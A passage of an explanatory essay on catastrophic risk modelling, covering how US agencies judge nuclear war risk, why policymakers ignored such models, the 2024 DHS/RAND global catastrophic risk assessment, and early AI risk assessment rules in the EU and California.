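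This advice suits the 2013 model, whose comparison of submarine patrols was more reliable than its headline figure of 2 percent a year. But comparisons are not enough for every decision. If one measure halves the risk of a mistaken launch and another cuts it by a fifth at the same cost, the first is better whatever the total risk is. Deciding whether the first is worth a billion dollars a year, however, requires an estimate of the total risk. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the measure prevents an average of one launch per century, at a cost of 100 billion dollars per launch prevented. If the risk is 0.02 percent a year, that cost is 10 trillion dollars. Reviewers of the government's bioterrorism assessment had also complained that its relative rankings were not enough for some decisions.

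### How American agencies judge nuclear risk

For the National Academies' second report, published in 2024, a committee spent seven months in classified meetings asking agencies how they assess nuclear risks. It found that most officials who set strategy on nuclear war rely on "intelligence-informed leadership judgment". Officials also often consider only the worst case or the most likely one, much as British planners did for pandemics.

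Judgement of this kind is quick, which matters in a crisis. But because of long-standing oversight rules, American intelligence agencies study foreign threats without analysing how those threats interact with American plans. An intelligence report might describe Russia's intentions well but leave out how an American military exercise would change them, and a model of escalation has to cover both.

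The National Academies committee found two broader efforts. In one, US Strategic Command assesses the "risk of strategic deterrence failure" for each nuclear-armed adversary. Its analysts update the assessments daily, and its commander summarises them each week for the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Officials also briefed the president on them at least twice early in the crisis over Ukraine. The committee does not report what any of these leaders decided because of the assessments.

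This assessment is qualitative and has little in common with a fault tree. Official planning documents limit it to threats that nuclear-armed adversaries pose to vital American interests, which excludes minor conflicts, new technologies such as AI, and accidental or inadvertent launches. The military's assessment therefore does not cover the disaster at the top of the 2013 fault tree.

The other effort, by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses PRA to model attacks by three kinds of terrorist group with hundreds of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials or devices. The committee thought this work followed at least some good practice, but could not tell how it guided strategy across the government. Other agencies either did not know about the two efforts or dismissed them.

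Estimates of the damage from nuclear weapons have gaps too. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which maintains the military's models, concentrates on immediate effects such as blast and leaves out economic and political ones. Its modellers were waiting for someone to issue a requirement before filling most of the gaps, so better methods would not help much unless someone also asked for the results.

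The committee recommended sharing Strategic Command's work more widely, and described how a permanent group drawing on many agencies could analyse the risk of nuclear weapons use. Several members had a professional stake in risk analysis, including Paté-Cornell, a co-chair, and Parnell and Bier, who had both taken part in the bioterrorism dispute. But officials inside and outside the Department of Defense also wanted broader analysis, and told the committee that someone other than the department should analyse the risk of nuclear war. The committee did not judge the quality of the existing assessments, so its findings show which methods officials use but not how well those methods work.

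### Why the models lacked an audience

Baum described the same problem from the modeller's side in 2018. He found that when policymakers talked about risk, they talked mostly about whichever part of it supported their position. Supporters of rapid disarmament emphasised the suffering a nuclear war would cause, while defenders of deterrence emphasised that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer. Neither side showed much interest in an analysis weighing the two effects against each other.

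Baum's reasons include that the risk is hard to quantify, the research is thin, and decision makers rarely ask for it. He also thinks analysts tend to assume that decision makers reason the way analysts do. His example is a 1995 paper by Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, in which one adviser tells a president there is a 20 percent chance that an attack is under way and another says 30 percent. The president gives both views equal weight and arrives at 25 percent. Baum calls this logically coherent but sees no connection to how presidents make decisions.

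He concluded that modellers should concentrate on outreach instead of building more models. They could work out policies that appeal to officials for other reasons, but they might have to start again with every decision. Or they could try to persuade officials to value risk analysis in general. In his brief experience, he had seen enough interest to think the second approach deserved more effort.

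Baum is probably right that better models alone would have changed little, but officials also had good reason to be cautious. In 2015 Baum compared the risks of nuclear and non-nuclear war and favoured rapid disarmament, largely because of the danger of nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. By the time he wrote his reflections, he was no longer convinced of this analysis. A government that had followed his first conclusion could not easily have reversed course three years later. Baum responds that more interest from officials could bring more support for research, and so better models.

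One much older calculation might have affected a decision. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project scientists examined whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that this was unlikely but did not definitively rule it out. Baum suggests that the test might not have gone ahead if the scientists had thought ignition more likely. Their question was far narrower than the overall risk of nuclear war, and it concerned physics rather than the choices of national leaders.

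### The measures that the 2013 model favoured

Barrett and colleagues found that keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coasts and taking missiles off alert part of the time would reduce the risk of a mistaken launch. There is no public sign that the United States and Russia have adopted either measure. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reported that several nuclear-armed states still kept weapons ready for use within minutes of an order, and that Cold War and post-Cold War arms control agreements had seriously eroded.

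The lack of public evidence is not conclusive, because countries keep submarine patrols secret and the proposal for part-time alert depends on the other side being unable to detect the changes. Even a public agreement would not show that the model had influenced the decision. Podvig had already proposed part-time alert before Barrett and colleagues analysed it, and a navy might move its submarines to save money or to make them harder to find. To credit the model with a decision, we would need evidence that officials had consulted it and would have chosen differently without it.

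### Six dangers in one assessment

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress made DHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency responsible for coordinating a much broader assessment, covering catastrophic and existential risks over the next thirty years. The act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation, and an existential risk as one that could cause human extinction (Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). Willis and colleagues at the RAND Corporation wrote the assessment, which DHS published around the end of October 2024.

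The assessment covers six dangers. The table shows how its summary expresses the likelihood of each.

| Danger | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | Devastates a city about every 100 years, a country every 100,000 years, the globe every 10 million years |
| Supervolcano | 0.0067 percent a year, or about once in 15,000 years |
| Climate change | Less than a 1 percent chance of warming above 4°C |
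| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to more than 80 percent |
| Pandemic | No number; human behaviour raises the likelihood, and science may lower the severity |
| AI | No number; "deeply uncertain" and dependent on human decisions |

The nuclear chapter lists other people's forecasts without choosing between them. Hellman's figure implies a 54 percent chance of a large-scale nuclear war by 2100, while specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave 8 percent for a nuclear catastrophe by the same date. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions, because the tournament counted only catastrophes that killed at least a tenth of humanity.

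Willis and colleagues describe the pathways to each catastrophe, to show where people could intervene, rather than making probabilities their main result. They give two reasons. Evidence on many of these dangers is so sparse that they would have little confidence in any estimate, and they expect even structured expert elicitation to fall short for very new or poorly understood risks. They also think that comparing such different dangers by probability would hide more information than it revealed.

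Their terminology makes the first reason harder to assess. They use "aleatory" for uncertainty that research could reduce and "epistemic" for what nobody can know, roughly the reverse of the usual meanings. They conclude that the true probability of nuclear war is unknowable. Under the usual definition, epistemic uncertainty would be a reason to collect more evidence about false alarms and crises.

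Pathways are useful for choosing safeguards against one danger, but not for deciding how a government should divide its money among six. Willis and colleagues advise developing plans where an assessment has adequate evidence, and doing research to reduce uncertainty elsewhere. This is reasonable for expensive, specialised measures, but taken too far it would favour well-understood dangers over larger ones. For example, their evidence is strong for asteroids and weak for AI, but that doesn't mean asteroids deserve more preparation.

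In their summary, Willis and colleagues even mark response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because the pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. This goes too far, since a city can prepare for a long power cut or a failure of its hospitals' computers without knowing whether an AI system will cause it. Willis and colleagues also expect the risks from AI to grow over the next decade as systems become more capable and more widely used, which gives planners a reason to prepare.

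### AI rules before AI methods

Reactor engineers developed PRA before regulators built it into their rules, but AI regulators have started with the rules. Measure 3.3 of the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to use "state of the art" methods of modelling systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to society. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI systems, also provides for risk assessments. But according to Jackson and colleagues, these rules leave most of the methods undefined, and there is no consensus on what the state of the art is.

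A company could currently choose between methods whose results are hard to compare. Murray and colleagues' scenarios give expected damage per year, and Jackson and colleagues' network gives the probability that a risk is intolerable. In a third approach, by Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors systematically examine a system's abilities, its knowledge, what it can act on and which parts of society it could affect, and trace how each could lead to harm. They then produce a report card that puts risks into broad bands and records the assumptions behind them. If three companies each used a different method, a regulator could not easily tell which company's system was the most dangerous.

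Two companies that use the same method could get very different risk estimates if one treats its safeguards as independent and the other allows for a shared cause of failure. Without a standard for handling shared causes, a company could report the lower figure and still say it had modelled the risk.

Companies' published safety frameworks are weak evidence of what the European and Californian rules have achieved, because companies began publishing them before those rules applied. Anthropic and OpenAI released their first frameworks in 2023, and 16 developers signed voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Most thresholds in these frameworks describe an AI system's abilities rather than the resulting harm, so a published framework is not a risk model by itself. Companies' filings with regulators could contain more detailed risk models.

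The rules could still give AI modellers the audience that Baum found nuclear war modellers lacked. Companies that have to assess their risks have a reason to pay for data and better methods, but also a reason to prefer methods that make their products look safe. Jackson and colleagues therefore want independent evaluation alongside the models, tiered disclosure of their contents, and institutions that can keep the models up to date.
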